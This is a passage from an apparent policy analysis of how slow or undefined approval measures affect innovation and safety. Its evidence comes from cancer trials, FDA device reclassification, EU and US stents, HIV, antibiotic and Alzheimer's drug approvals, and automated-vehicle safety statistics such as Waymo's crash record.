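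Budish and his colleagues counted trials for each type and stage of cancer and compared the counts with five-year survival, which they used as a stand-in for how long a trial must last. Cancers with a survival rate 10 percentage points higher had roughly 9% fewer trials. This correlation proves little by itself, because firms might avoid early-stage cancers for other reasons, such as surgery already working well or the science being harder.

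The researchers therefore looked at blood cancers, for which the FDA has long accepted surrogate endpoints, quickly measured signs such as blood counts that stand in for survival. These endpoints allow short trials even when patients live for a long time, and the shortage of trials for such patients largely disappears. The researchers also compared private trials with publicly funded ones, whose sponsors have less reason to worry about patents, and found a much larger shortage in the private trials. They estimated that American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long waits for proof.

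Blood cancers have different endpoints from solid tumours, but doctors can also sample them more easily and may understand them better. The estimate of lost years assumes that extra research on other cancers would have been about as productive as research on blood cancers. A surrogate endpoint helps patients only if it predicts the outcome that matters, and people later disputed whether the surrogates used for HIV and Alzheimer's drugs did.

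Survival is about as widely accepted as a metric can be, but it is slow to measure. An agreed metric can therefore hold back products if it takes nine years to measure, and a developer deciding what to work on may care as much about the speed of a test as about whether one exists.

Patents on medical devices also run while the devices await approval. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of European device rules, describes a 2026 model in which three extra years of protection for the highest-risk devices would raise development effort aimed at the EU market by about 13%. According to the review, the claim that delays under the EU's newer rules reduce innovation rested until recently largely on self-reports from people in the field.

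Delay may also affect who innovates. In Stern's data, small private firms without a large parent made up 7% to 17% of pioneers, depending on the definition, and 14% to 23% of the firms that followed. One would expect a gap in this direction if pioneering costs more, but the statistical evidence for it is weak.

A larger body of evidence on entry comes from changes in the rules. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied established types of device that the FDA moved to a lower risk class. Twelve types, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, went from Class III to Class II. Another 56, such as ventilator tubing, went from Class II to Class I, where a maker generally only has to register its facility. Rogers compared changes in each type with changes over the same years in similar types that the FDA did not reclassify. The two groups had followed similar trends before the moves.

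After device types moved from Class III to Class II, patent filings and new device submissions rose by 140% to 337%, depending on the comparison group. New firm entry rose by 600%, but from a base of only about one firm per device type every ten years, so the increase was a little over one firm every two years. Moves from Class II to Class I had smaller effects. The number of new firms filing patents rose by 72%. Total patents rose by 62%, but this increase was not statistically significant relative to Rogers's preferred comparison group.

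The sizes of these effects are not settled. Rogers's November 2023 draft of *Regulating the Innovators* reported effects in the same direction, but larger. New entry rose tenfold rather than 600% after the first kind of move, and new entrants rose 200% rather than 72% after the second.

Rogers excluded moves that manufacturers had requested. In those cases, patents jumped in the year of the announcement, and the long-run rise was more than twice as large as in the cases the study included. This gives some idea of how misleading dates can be when an industry lobbies for a new rule because it has products ready.

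The moves from Class III to Class II also changed two things at once. Firms could use the 510(k) route instead of full premarket approval, and they gained a known standard, the predicate device. In a survey of mostly young companies, the average cost was $75 million for premarket approval and $24 million for the 510(k) route. Rogers's estimates cover both changes together, so we can't tell from them how much of the new entry came from having the standard.

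### What less testing costs

Faster approval may not be worthwhile if more patients get hurt. Rogers found no consistent, statistically significant change in serious adverse events after device types moved from Class III to Class II, though the preferred comparison suggests a rise in hospital stays large enough to matter. ProMarket's *For the FDA Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023), a summary of the research, reported an increase in hospital stays but not in deaths or life-threatening events. Part of the rise could come from more people using the devices. Rogers could link only three of the twelve device types to records of medical procedures, too few to adjust for use.

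After the moves from Class II to Class I, safety improved. Hospital stays fell by 61% to 71%, and inventors mentioned safety more often in their patents. Rogers attributes this to the threat of lawsuits. FDA clearance had given makers of Class II devices a defence in court, and they lost it when the FDA stopped reviewing their products. The improvement was concentrated among large firms, which cannot escape a big judgment by going bankrupt. In 2015, the FDA deregulated another group of devices whose makers had already lost the legal defence, and safety did not change. These two results make the explanation fairly convincing for simple products whose defects a court can trace to a manufacturer.

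The age of a device also mattered. Rogers estimates that moving a device type from Class III to Class II raises the share of reported events that are serious if the type is less than about 30 years old, and lowers it if the type is older. For moves from Class II to Class I, the threshold is about 63 years. The exact ages deserve little weight, since the first estimate is based on few device types, but the pattern makes sense because regulators and firms have had longer to learn how older products fail. In a separate article on high-risk heart devices, Stern (2017) and colleagues found that shorter reviews were associated with a greater likelihood of adverse-event reports. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to count all time saved in review as a benefit.

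Another way to measure the burden of approval rules is to follow one product under two sets of them. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) does this for coronary stents from 2004 to 2013, using monthly prices and quantities from many hospitals. In the EU, private certification bodies checked that a stent was safe. The US FDA also required proof that it worked, which often meant a large randomised trial.

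On average, European doctors could choose from 39 stents and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe 10 months earlier. But firms could sell stents in the EU without a published clinical trial, and just 20% of the stents sold only there had one, compared with 85% of those the FDA had approved. The trials for the FDA-approved stents were also 4.7 times as large.

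Grennan and Town tested whether the extra evidence was worth having by studying stents already on sale in Europe while American trials of them were still running. As trial results came in, doctors' use of these stents became steadier and rose, as expected if doctors learn from trials and dislike uncertainty. Use of stents that were not in American trials showed neither change, even though doctors had been about as unsure of them at the start. European patients were benefiting from tests that only the American rules required.

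Hospitals learned almost nothing about a stent's quality from ordinary use, because nobody systematically linked the stents doctors implanted to patients' outcomes. People learn from using a technology only if someone records the results, which is a problem for Joshua Gans's argument that society should adopt a technology sooner to discover its harms.

Grennan and Town then built a model of the market to weigh the delay from testing against the information it provides. In the model, requiring trials at least six months longer in Europe would raise the total benefit to patients, hospitals and manufacturers by 5% to 8%. They could not distinguish the American rules from the best possible ones. If monitoring after sale could teach as much as a trial at no extra cost, the gain would be 19%, because regulators could let products in earlier without leaving doctors uninformed.

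These figures cover only stents that had already been invented. They leave out any products that costly testing discouraged firms from developing, a loss that Budish and Rogers tried to measure. They also come from a market where the buyers are heart specialists who follow clinical trials closely, and ordinary buyers might learn much less from a published result.

### What approval records leave out

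Stern's sample contains only devices that the FDA eventually approved. Outright rejection at the end of a full review is very rare, but an unknown number of firms get permission to run a trial and then never apply. Stern limited the finding to "the kind of device that ultimately gets approval" when answering questions about the work online in 2013.

Leaving out withdrawn applications could hide much of the effect. Suppose ten pioneers apply, six get an answer in 20 months, and the other four would have needed 40. The average across all ten would be 28 months. If the four run out of money while waiting and withdraw, the records show an average of only 20. Henry and Ottaviani's model predicts this kind of early abandonment when an evaluator can keep asking for more evidence.

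Selection can also make guidance look more effective than it is. Once the FDA publishes its criteria, firms with weak evidence may decide not to apply. Reviews would then get shorter because the applications had improved, even if the same application took as long as before. Clear criteria might instead attract firms that hope to just meet them, as Carpenter and Ting's model suggests, and that could lengthen reviews. Stern's data cannot separate these possibilities.

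Stern's 7.2 months also excludes the time before a firm applies for approval. Rising and Moscovitch (2015), in *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices*, examined 27 devices that the FDA had reviewed with priority and approved between 2006 and 2013. The main trial took a median of three years, and some took about seven. A firm that doesn't know what the agency will accept may also lose time choosing a trial, or run the wrong one.

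The other studies avoid some of these problems. Budish and his colleagues counted trials and Rogers counted patents, and both counts include projects that later failed. Grennan and Town observed the 81% of European stents that never reached the United States, but no study can count the stents that no one tried to build.

### Products that need no approval

Every estimate here comes from products that needed approval before sale, since even the lighter European rules required a certificate. Stern's mechanism, in which better guidance shortens review, depends on that requirement. American law does not require developers of frontier AI models to get approval before release, so the 41% figure does not apply to release dates. It may be relevant to adoption, since hospitals and banks have their own reviewers.

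The stent comparison suggests that looser rules speed release. Where less proof was required, many more products came out, they came out sooner, and most had no published trial behind them. If the pattern holds beyond these data, a technology with no approval requirement should spread even faster, while the evidence needed for a metric should stay scarce because firms can sell without it. This is consistent with the model by Figueroa and colleagues, in which firms avoid investigating their own products, but not with the idea that missing metrics always cause delay.

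Rogers's Class I devices are the closest in these studies to an open regime, since most of their makers could sell without review and be sued afterwards. Their safety record improved, but this result may not carry over to AI. The FDA had picked many of these device types because they had caused few injuries, and many were decades old. Frontier AI is much younger than either of the ages at which Rogers's estimates become favourable. Liability also gives a firm a reason to be careful only if someone can show that its product caused the harm and the firm has enough money to pay.

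The cancer result may even reverse in an open regime, where a harm that takes nine years to show up does not delay the release.

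## Drugs whose approval measures were missing or disputed

Histories of particular drugs reveal more about how a regulator comes to accept a measure than averages over hundreds of products do, because the dates of the dispute can be compared with the dates of approval. If a missing measure delays approval, drugs should stall while the measure is unsettled and proceed once the regulator accepts one. Four American cases allow a rough test: the 1962 rule that drugs must work, and the later approval of drugs for HIV, bacterial infections and Alzheimer's disease.

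### The 1962 efficacy rule

From 1938, American drug makers had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. If the agency did not object within 60 days, which it could extend to 180, the company could start selling the drug. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in Europe, Congress abolished this automatic approval and required proof that each drug worked.

The proof had to come from "adequate and well-controlled" studies, but the law defined neither term. Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* describes companies as largely "on their own" in the early years. They learned what the FDA wanted mainly from letters explaining its rejections. FDA staff were reluctant to help design trials because they feared losing their neutrality when judging the results. Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, recalled in Quality Digest's *The Advancement of Controlled Clinical Trials*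 (2008) that in 1962 most people did not know how to run a controlled trial.

In September 1969, the FDA issued its first rules describing the evidence it would accept, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970). The court struck those rules down because the agency had not asked for comments, and the FDA reissued them in May 1970. The industry's trade association seemed to accept the criteria as scientifically sound for entirely new drugs and mainly objected to applying them to drugs already on sale. For new drugs, the measure had been missing for more than seven years but drew little dispute once it appeared.

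Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs with a new chemical formula fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 a year in 1963–70. Some of the fall came before the law, since the count dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before Congress acted. Peltzman therefore built a model in which companies develop more drugs when sales of prescriptions and doctors' services grow, and fewer when many drugs are already available. The model, fitted to data from 1948 to 1962, reproduces the earlier fall and predicts about 41 new drugs a year after 1962 if the law had not changed. Peltzman attributed the whole gap to the law and estimated that it cost consumers as much as a 5–10% tax on drug purchases would, leaving aside any effect on safety.

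Other things changed at the same time as the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, point out that Peltzman's model includes only demand, so it attributes to the law anything that made drugs harder to discover or develop. Chemists may have used up the easy discoveries of the 1950s. Thalidomide may have made companies and doctors more cautious even without a new law, and better toxicology made testing more expensive.

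Britain offers a partial check, because it shared these changes but did not require formal proof that drugs worked until 1971. According to figures Peltzman cites, the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. Shared causes cannot explain that drop. The comparison may understate the effect of American law, since British companies developed drugs for American buyers too.

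Peltzman's estimate of the benefits has held up less well. He found that patients had wasted little money on ineffective drugs before 1962. The FDA's review of about 4,000 older formulations seemed to support him, since panels of doctors rated only about 7% as ineffective. But most received verdicts such as "probably effective" or "possibly effective". By 1984, when it had nearly finished reviewing these cases, the FDA had concluded that about a third of the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 were ineffective. Legally, this meant they lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness. Some may have worked without anyone proving it, but doctors had still been prescribing many drugs that could not meet the later standard.

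Critics also complained of a "drug lag" behind other countries. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared American and British drugs from 1962 to 1971 and concluded that Americans had lost more from caution than they had gained. Seidman recounts in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that the FDA told a Senate hearing in 1973 that Americans lacked no valuable drug "known to be safe and effective". The claim was nearly circular, because the agency counted a drug as known to be safe and effective only if the evidence met its own standard. In 1974 the head of its drugs bureau conceded that some drugs sold abroad might be more effective, safer or more convenient.

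The lag could also protect people. One missing drug that critics named was practolol, a British heart drug that affected the lungs less than the American alternative. Its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s after it damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings.

It is harder to say how much of the delay came from the undefined standard. Reviews stayed slow after 1970, which suggests it was not the main cause. They had averaged about seven months in the late 1950s. Drugs submitted in 1975 and later approved took about 20 months, according to GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (1980), a report by Congress's auditors. Of the 14 important drugs the auditors examined, 13 had reached at least one foreign country first. Propranolol, for high blood pressure, had been available in Britain more than seven years earlier.

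GAO listed imprecise guidelines first among the causes, followed by scientific disagreements between the FDA and companies. The 1970 rules defined a controlled trial but did not specify what a company should measure in patients with epilepsy, or how much improvement was enough. GAO also listed slow feedback, long chemistry reviews and incomplete applications. GAO's *Results Encouraging but Progress Slow* found that when the FDA worked on several of these problems at once, important drugs submitted in 1979–80 moved through review 36% faster than those submitted in 1976–77. Nobody can tell how much of the gain came from clearer guidelines.

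Sometimes an individual official held up approvals. The FDA approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, and several staff members told Seidman that one official was responsible, who distrusted drug companies and thought there were already enough drugs. Approvals resumed after managers reorganised the office, although the law had not changed.

The 1962 rule is good evidence that a demanding new burden of proof reduces the supply of new products, but weaker evidence that leaving the required proof undefined has the same effect. Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968. Most of that work would still have been necessary if the required proof had been clearly defined.

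### HIV and the search for a faster measure

Vogel (1989) notes in *AIDS and the politics of drug lag* that critics of the 1962 law had almost no political influence for most of this period. Seidman had suggested that this was because Congress reacts to victims it can see, and people who die waiting for a drug are usually hard to identify. People with AIDS, however, were easy to identify, and in October 1988 more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to treatment.

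The first HIV drug, zidovudine (AZT), was approved very quickly. It did not need a surrogate endpoint because untreated patients were dying so fast that a short trial could measure deaths directly. The main trial began in February 1986 with 282 patients who had AIDS or a related illness. The organisers stopped it that September, when 19 patients on placebo had died and only one on AZT. The FDA approved the drug in March 1987, 13 months after the trial began.

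That advantage disappeared as treatment improved and researchers began testing drugs in healthier people. HIV destroys CD4 cells, white blood cells that coordinate the immune response, and patients with fewer of them are more likely to become ill. The CD4 count was an obvious candidate for a surrogate because a drug's effect on it shows up within weeks or months. In October 1991 the FDA approved didanosine largely because it raised these counts. About ten months later, in August 1992, a published trial of 913 patients showed that switching from AZT to didanosine delayed illness.

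In December 1992 the agency turned this practice into a general rule, called accelerated approval. A company could sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug improved a surrogate measure "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients, but the company had to finish trials afterwards to confirm the benefit.

The FDA built an approval route on the CD4 count, which soon turned out to be a flawed surrogate. Concorde, a British and French trial with about 1,750 participants, compared people who took AZT before they had symptoms with people who waited. Those who started early had higher CD4 counts, but after three years 92% of them were alive, compared with 94% of those who waited.

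Viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, was a better measure. In 1996 John Mellors and colleagues reported that it predicted who would develop AIDS and die. Combined trial data then showed that patients whose viral load fell further, and stayed down for longer, were less likely to become ill. The FDA later accepted viral load for full approval as well as accelerated approval. In its 2002 guidance, the agency generally asked for 24 weeks of data for accelerated approval and 48 weeks for full approval.

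| Drug | Approved | Main evidence | Length of FDA review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zidovudine (AZT) | March 1987 | Deaths | 107 days |
| Didanosine | October 1991 | CD4 count | About 6 months |
| Saquinavir | December 1995 | CD4 count and viral load | 97 days |
| Ritonavir | March 1996 | CD4 count and viral load, plus illness and deaths | 72 days |
| Indinavir | March 1996 | CD4 count and viral load | 42 days |

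Reviews became shorter, though the agency was also under intense pressure to hurry, and the drugs of 1995–96 were much more powerful than earlier ones. The whole path from trial to approval did not shorten compared with AZT. Raltegravir, a later HIV drug, received accelerated approval in October 2007, about a year and a half after its main trials began in early 2006. But by then patients in trials had other effective drugs and few died, so a trial that counted deaths would have needed to be enormous or last many years. The surrogate measure kept approval fast after counting deaths had become slow. This fits the finding by Budish and colleagues that slow endpoints discourage research.

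### Antibiotics and the missing margin

Giving a placebo to someone with a serious infection is usually unethical when an effective antibiotic exists. Companies therefore compare a new antibiotic with an old one and try to show that the new drug is not much worse. The non-inferiority margin is the largest shortfall the regulator will tolerate.

Suppose the old drug cures 85% of 300 patients and the new one cures 83% of another 300. Allowing for chance, the new drug could plausibly be anywhere from 8 percentage points worse to 4 points better. It passes if the margin is 10 points and fails if the margin is 5. A smaller margin also requires a larger trial. If both drugs really cure 85% of patients, a company needs about 270 patients per group for a 90% chance of passing with a 10-point margin, and about 1,070 per group with a 5-point margin.

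A margin makes sense only if the old drug is known to beat no treatment by more than that amount. Many people with sinusitis or bronchitis recover on their own. Suppose 80% would recover without any drug and the old antibiotic cures 85%. A new antibiotic that is 8 points worse could pass with a 10-point margin, even though it cures only 77% and patients would do better with no treatment.

In 1992 the FDA had published margins of 10 to 20 points, depending on the cure rate. It stopped relying on them in 2001 because of doubts like these, but had no full replacement. The argument became much more heated because of Ketek, an antibiotic from the French company Aventis. The FDA approved it in 2004 for pneumonia, sinusitis and bronchitis, based on non-inferiority trials. Doctors then reported severe liver damage in patients, and congressional investigators examined a large safety study in which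 one of the doctors had committed fraud. The fraud had nothing to do with margins, but the known risk led people to ask what benefit justified it. For sinusitis and bronchitis, the milder illnesses, the trials could not show that Ketek worked better than no treatment. The FDA withdrew its approval for both in February 2007.

Companies that had designed trials under the old expectations found that those trials were no longer enough. In October 2006 the FDA turned down faropenem, an antibiotic from the small company Replidyne, and asked for trials showing that it worked better than a placebo or another drug in sinusitis and bronchitis. In 2008 Pfizer withdrew its application for dalbavancin, a treatment for skin infections first submitted in 2004, to run another trial.

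The FDA rebuilt the measure one disease at a time. For skin infections, its researchers used studies from the 1930s, before antibiotics were common, to estimate how patients fared without them. The drugs' effect was clearest in the first few days. In guidance completed in 2013, the agency therefore recommended measuring whether the infected area had shrunk by at least 20% after 48 to 72 hours, and it accepted a 10-point margin. Dalbavancin, by then owned by another company, passed new trials that measured early response and won approval in May 2014, nearly ten years after the first application. The agency approved three more antibiotics that year.

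The rival explanation is low sales, because patients take antibiotics for only a week or two and doctors save the best new ones for emergencies. American approvals of new antibiotics fell from 16 in 1983–87 to 7 in 1998–2002, mostly before the FDA abandoned its margins. A settled test did not make the business profitable either. Achaogen won approval for an antibiotic in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the following April.

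Kållberg, Mathiesen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 experts in Europe and the United States, most of whom had worked on drug approval, for *The role of drug regulatory authorities and health technology assessment agencies*. The experts agreed that weak economic incentives were the main barrier to new antibiotics and did not consider the approval process a major barrier. Regulators are not neutral judges of their own process, and the interviews began in late 2017, after the worst of the confusion over margins. But Kållberg and colleagues concluded that the lack of a shared approach to limited trial data was still keeping some antibiotics from the market.

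The GAIN Act of 2012 gave certain new antibiotics five more years of protection from competition. Zhao found that companies' development decisions responded to the larger market they expected, and that the effects were larger for drugs with older, unexpired patents, which gain most from the extra protection. The law also required the FDA to update its trial guidance, so a simple before-and-after comparison could not separate the effects of the two changes. The pattern by patent age suggests that companies were responding to the financial incentive, because clearer guidance should have helped drugs with new and old patents alike.

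Poor returns better explain the long decline in antibiotics. The missing margin explains why particular drugs that companies had already paid to develop were delayed for years or never reached the market. It probably also made the commercial problem worse, because a company that cannot predict the size of its trial cannot predict whether the drug will earn back the trial's cost.

### Alzheimer's disease and a disputed surrogate

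Alzheimer's disease develops over many years before symptoms appear, so a trial of early treatment may take a very long time. In January 2021, the only approved drugs for it treated symptoms. That month, Mahlich, Bartol and Dheban listed accepting surrogate endpoints among the possible remedies for diseases like this in *Can adaptive clinical trials help to solve the productivity crisis* (2021). All three worked for or with Janssen, a drug company with an interest in the answer.

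The leading candidate for a surrogate was amyloid, a protein that forms clumps in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Many researchers think it helps cause the disease, but several drugs aimed at it had failed to help patients.

Biogen's aducanumab removed a lot of amyloid. Biogen stopped the drug's two main trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure. Later data from one trial showed that patients on the high dose had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial found no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether it was reasonable to treat the successful trial as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain.

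FDA officials had told the advisers that they were not using amyloid as a surrogate. In June 2021 the agency used it as one, granting aducanumab accelerated approval because the drug reduced amyloid. Three advisers resigned. Aducanumab had not met the usual standard of better memory and daily functioning, and the FDA approved it by switching to a measure whose value was disputed. Biogen's follow-up trial was not due to produce its main results until about 2026, so the switch may have brought approval forward by around five years, assuming the drug would have passed the trial.

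Aducanumab was not used much after its approval. European regulators refused to approve it in December 2021. In April 2022 Medicare, the American health programme for older people, decided to pay for it only in clinical trials, because it was not convinced that patients benefited. Biogen had priced the drug at $56,000 a year, and sales in 2021 were about $3 million. In January 2024 Biogen said it would stop selling aducanumab and end the follow-up trial so that it could spend the money on other Alzheimer's drugs.

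Later drugs gave some support to amyloid as a surrogate measure. Lecanemab, from Biogen and the Japanese company Eisai, won accelerated approval in January 2023 for reducing amyloid. It won full approval that July, after a trial of about 1,800 people found 27% slower decline over 18 months. Using the surrogate brought approval forward by only six months, because the larger trial was already under way. Donanemab, from Eli Lilly, also cleared amyloid, but the FDA refused it accelerated approval in January 2023 because too few patients had taken it for a full year. The agency approved it in July 2024, after a trial showed slower decline.

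These results make it more plausible that removing enough amyloid helps, but they do not show that the FDA was right about aducanumab. Lecanemab's benefit was 0.45 points on the same 18-point scale, and doctors disagree about whether patients would notice it. Both drugs can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. Another amyloid drug, gantenerumab, removed less of the protein than its maker expected and failed to slow decline in two large trials. Amyloid is still a poor predictor of how much a particular patient will benefit.

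### Whose agreement opened the gate

The 1962 rule fits the proposed mechanism only loosely, since approvals did not recover when the FDA defined the rule's terms. In the other three cases, drugs moved forward once the agency accepted a measure, and the quality of the measure had little effect on the timing. The FDA approved HIV drugs using both viral load, a sound measure, and the CD4 count, a flawed one. The old antibiotic margins could allow approval of a drug that was worse than no treatment, and replacing them with better ones delayed products for years.

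Approval did not require general agreement either. The FDA's advisers opposed aducanumab, but only the FDA's own acceptance counted at that stage, and it approved the drug. Medicare's doubts mattered at the next stage, when someone had to pay for it.

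## Automated vehicles under different rules of proof

Automated vehicles allow a closer comparison of legal rules than drugs do, because much the same car can carry passengers in Phoenix with little paperwork, needs state permits in San Francisco and must wait for legislation in London. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs taxis that do all the driving themselves within set areas and conditions. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) put its fleet at about 4,000 by October 2026, and *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reported that the taxis operated in 15 metropolitan areas, all in the United States. Britain still had no self-driving service at scale in June 2026. Neither country had an agreed measure of how safe a driverless car must be, so something else must explain at least part of the difference.

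### How many miles would prove it

The obvious measure of safety is deaths per mile. The rate for American drivers in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far a driverless fleet would have to travel to show that its rate was no higher.

Suppose a fleet kills people at exactly the human rate. The chance of getting through any one mile without a death is R = 1 − 0.0000000109, and the chance of getting through n miles is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. For 95% confidence, n must be so large that this fleet would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

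Rⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(R) ≈ 275 million miles

A more dangerous fleet would be even less likely to have a clean record over that distance, so a clean record is also good evidence that the fleet is not more dangerous. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

That figure is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. After a single death, the same method requires about 435 million miles. The test also fails many good fleets. One that was twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so they take fewer miles to measure:

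| What the fleet must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if the event never happens | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| 20% better than human drivers (95% confidence, 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

Safer roads make the proof harder. Britain has about one death per 192 million miles, which raises the 275 million to about 575 million.

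The calculation also assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same, as the safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini pointed out in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Developers update their software often, so strictly speaking, each new version would have to start from zero.

Nearly everyone accepts deaths per mile as a metric, but nobody can apply it before release, so a regulator who required this proof in advance would approve no automated vehicles. Survival in early-stage cancer trials is a similar metric, except that patients can enrol in a trial before the drug goes on sale. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that nobody might be able to gauge the safety of these cars until a great many were on the road.

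### Judging a car without counting deaths

Most studies therefore compare automated vehicles' injuries or crashes with those of human drivers in the same places. Even this comparison is difficult, because companies running driverless cars have had to report scrapes that a human driver would ignore, while people never report about half of all crashes. Road type also matters, since the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania varies about fivefold between types of road.

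Scenario tests put a car through chosen situations in simulation or on a track. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. It showed 6 of the 14 skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Such tests can expose an unsafe system without hundreds of millions of miles of driving on public roads. It is harder to tell whether a car that passes will have few serious crashes, because the testers may not have thought of the situations that cause them.

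"Positive risk balance" means that automated driving should cause less harm overall than human driving. A German government ethics commission proposed it in 2017 as a condition for licensing, and German carmakers adopted it as their main guide. It sets a threshold but doesn't specify which harms to count, which drivers to compare with, or how to measure the harm.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, accept positive risk balance as necessary but argue that it is not enough, because the average can improve while one group becomes less safe. They imagine a fleet that halves total deaths but kills only children getting on or off school buses. They doubt the public would accept that fleet, or one whose remaining deaths all came from running stop signs.

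Comparing an automated vehicle with the average car can also make its driving software look safer than it is. Suppose a new automated vehicle has 10% fewer fatal crashes than the average car, entirely because it has automatic emergency braking and many older cars do not. The software could drive worse than a person would in the same vehicle, and the comparison would not show it. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy". They add that human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, while one faulty update could cause the same mistake in hundreds of cars on the same day.

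The main argument on the other side is that delay also leads to deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) reported that requiring nearly flawless cars could lead to hundreds of thousands more deaths over time, because cars improve faster once they are in use. This is a version of Joshua Gans's case for learning through adoption. But it is an argument against demanding perfection, which Koopman and Widen don't do.

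*How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, a later essay by Koopman, proposes several minimum standards in place of one score. A car would have to match human drivers on average harm, avoid shifting risk onto any identifiable group, obey the rules of the road and have no unresolved defects of the kind that lead to recalls. Once a car met a standard, the possibility of improving on it further would be no reason to delay deployment. These standards seem closer than a single score to how people react. In December 2025, for example, Waymo recalled its software after cars had driven past stopped school buses, although its average injury record was very good. But each extra standard needs its own measurement, so in an approval regime Koopman's list could take longer to agree on than a single number.

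Safety cases are meant to bring such evidence together. Waymo uses one, along with its own acceptance criteria, to decide whether each new version of its system is ready, and later uses crash statistics to check that process. Before release, the company therefore judges its system against criteria it set itself, and outsiders mostly see the results later.

### Waymo's record

Waymo's *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million by the end of March, so the fleet drove about 50 million miles in the next three months. The company reports that its vehicles had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers did, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death.

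| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 |
| All areas | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 |

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file under federal law. The human benchmark comes from police records and traffic counts in the same counties. Waymo leaves out motorways, gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury figure to account for unreported crashes. It publishes the data so others can repeat the calculation.

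The serious-injury result is based on about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, but 3 crashes are too few to support strong conclusions about any one city or software version. The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. *Safety Impact* does not adjust for time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow.

Empty cars are another complication. Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their miles without a passenger, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag inflated fell by 82% as well, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

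Insurance claims partly address the objection about old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. But Waymo supplied the data and worked on the study with the insurer Swiss Re.

The best independent check on Waymo's safety figures is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. IIHS researchers read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive.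 The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, though on a small sample. For injuries, the institute found an 81% reduction, very close to Waymo's own figure.

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers in the same places. It is not yet clear whether they also reduce deaths, and Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test for a difference in fatal crashes. The fleet has nearly reached the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that calculation assumed a national death rate and no deaths during those miles. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone.

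Nobody can do the same calculation for Waymo's rivals. American companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and every driverless operator except Waymo withholds its mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the types of crash each company has, but this cannot show how often each company's cars crash.

### American permission

The United States has no federal test of whether a car can drive itself. Federal safety standards cover the vehicle and assume a human driver. Fraade-Blanar notes in *Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?* that they do not address automated driving systems. Waymo has mostly added sensors and software to ordinary cars with steering wheels. The manufacturer certifies the car, and the software needs no federal approval.

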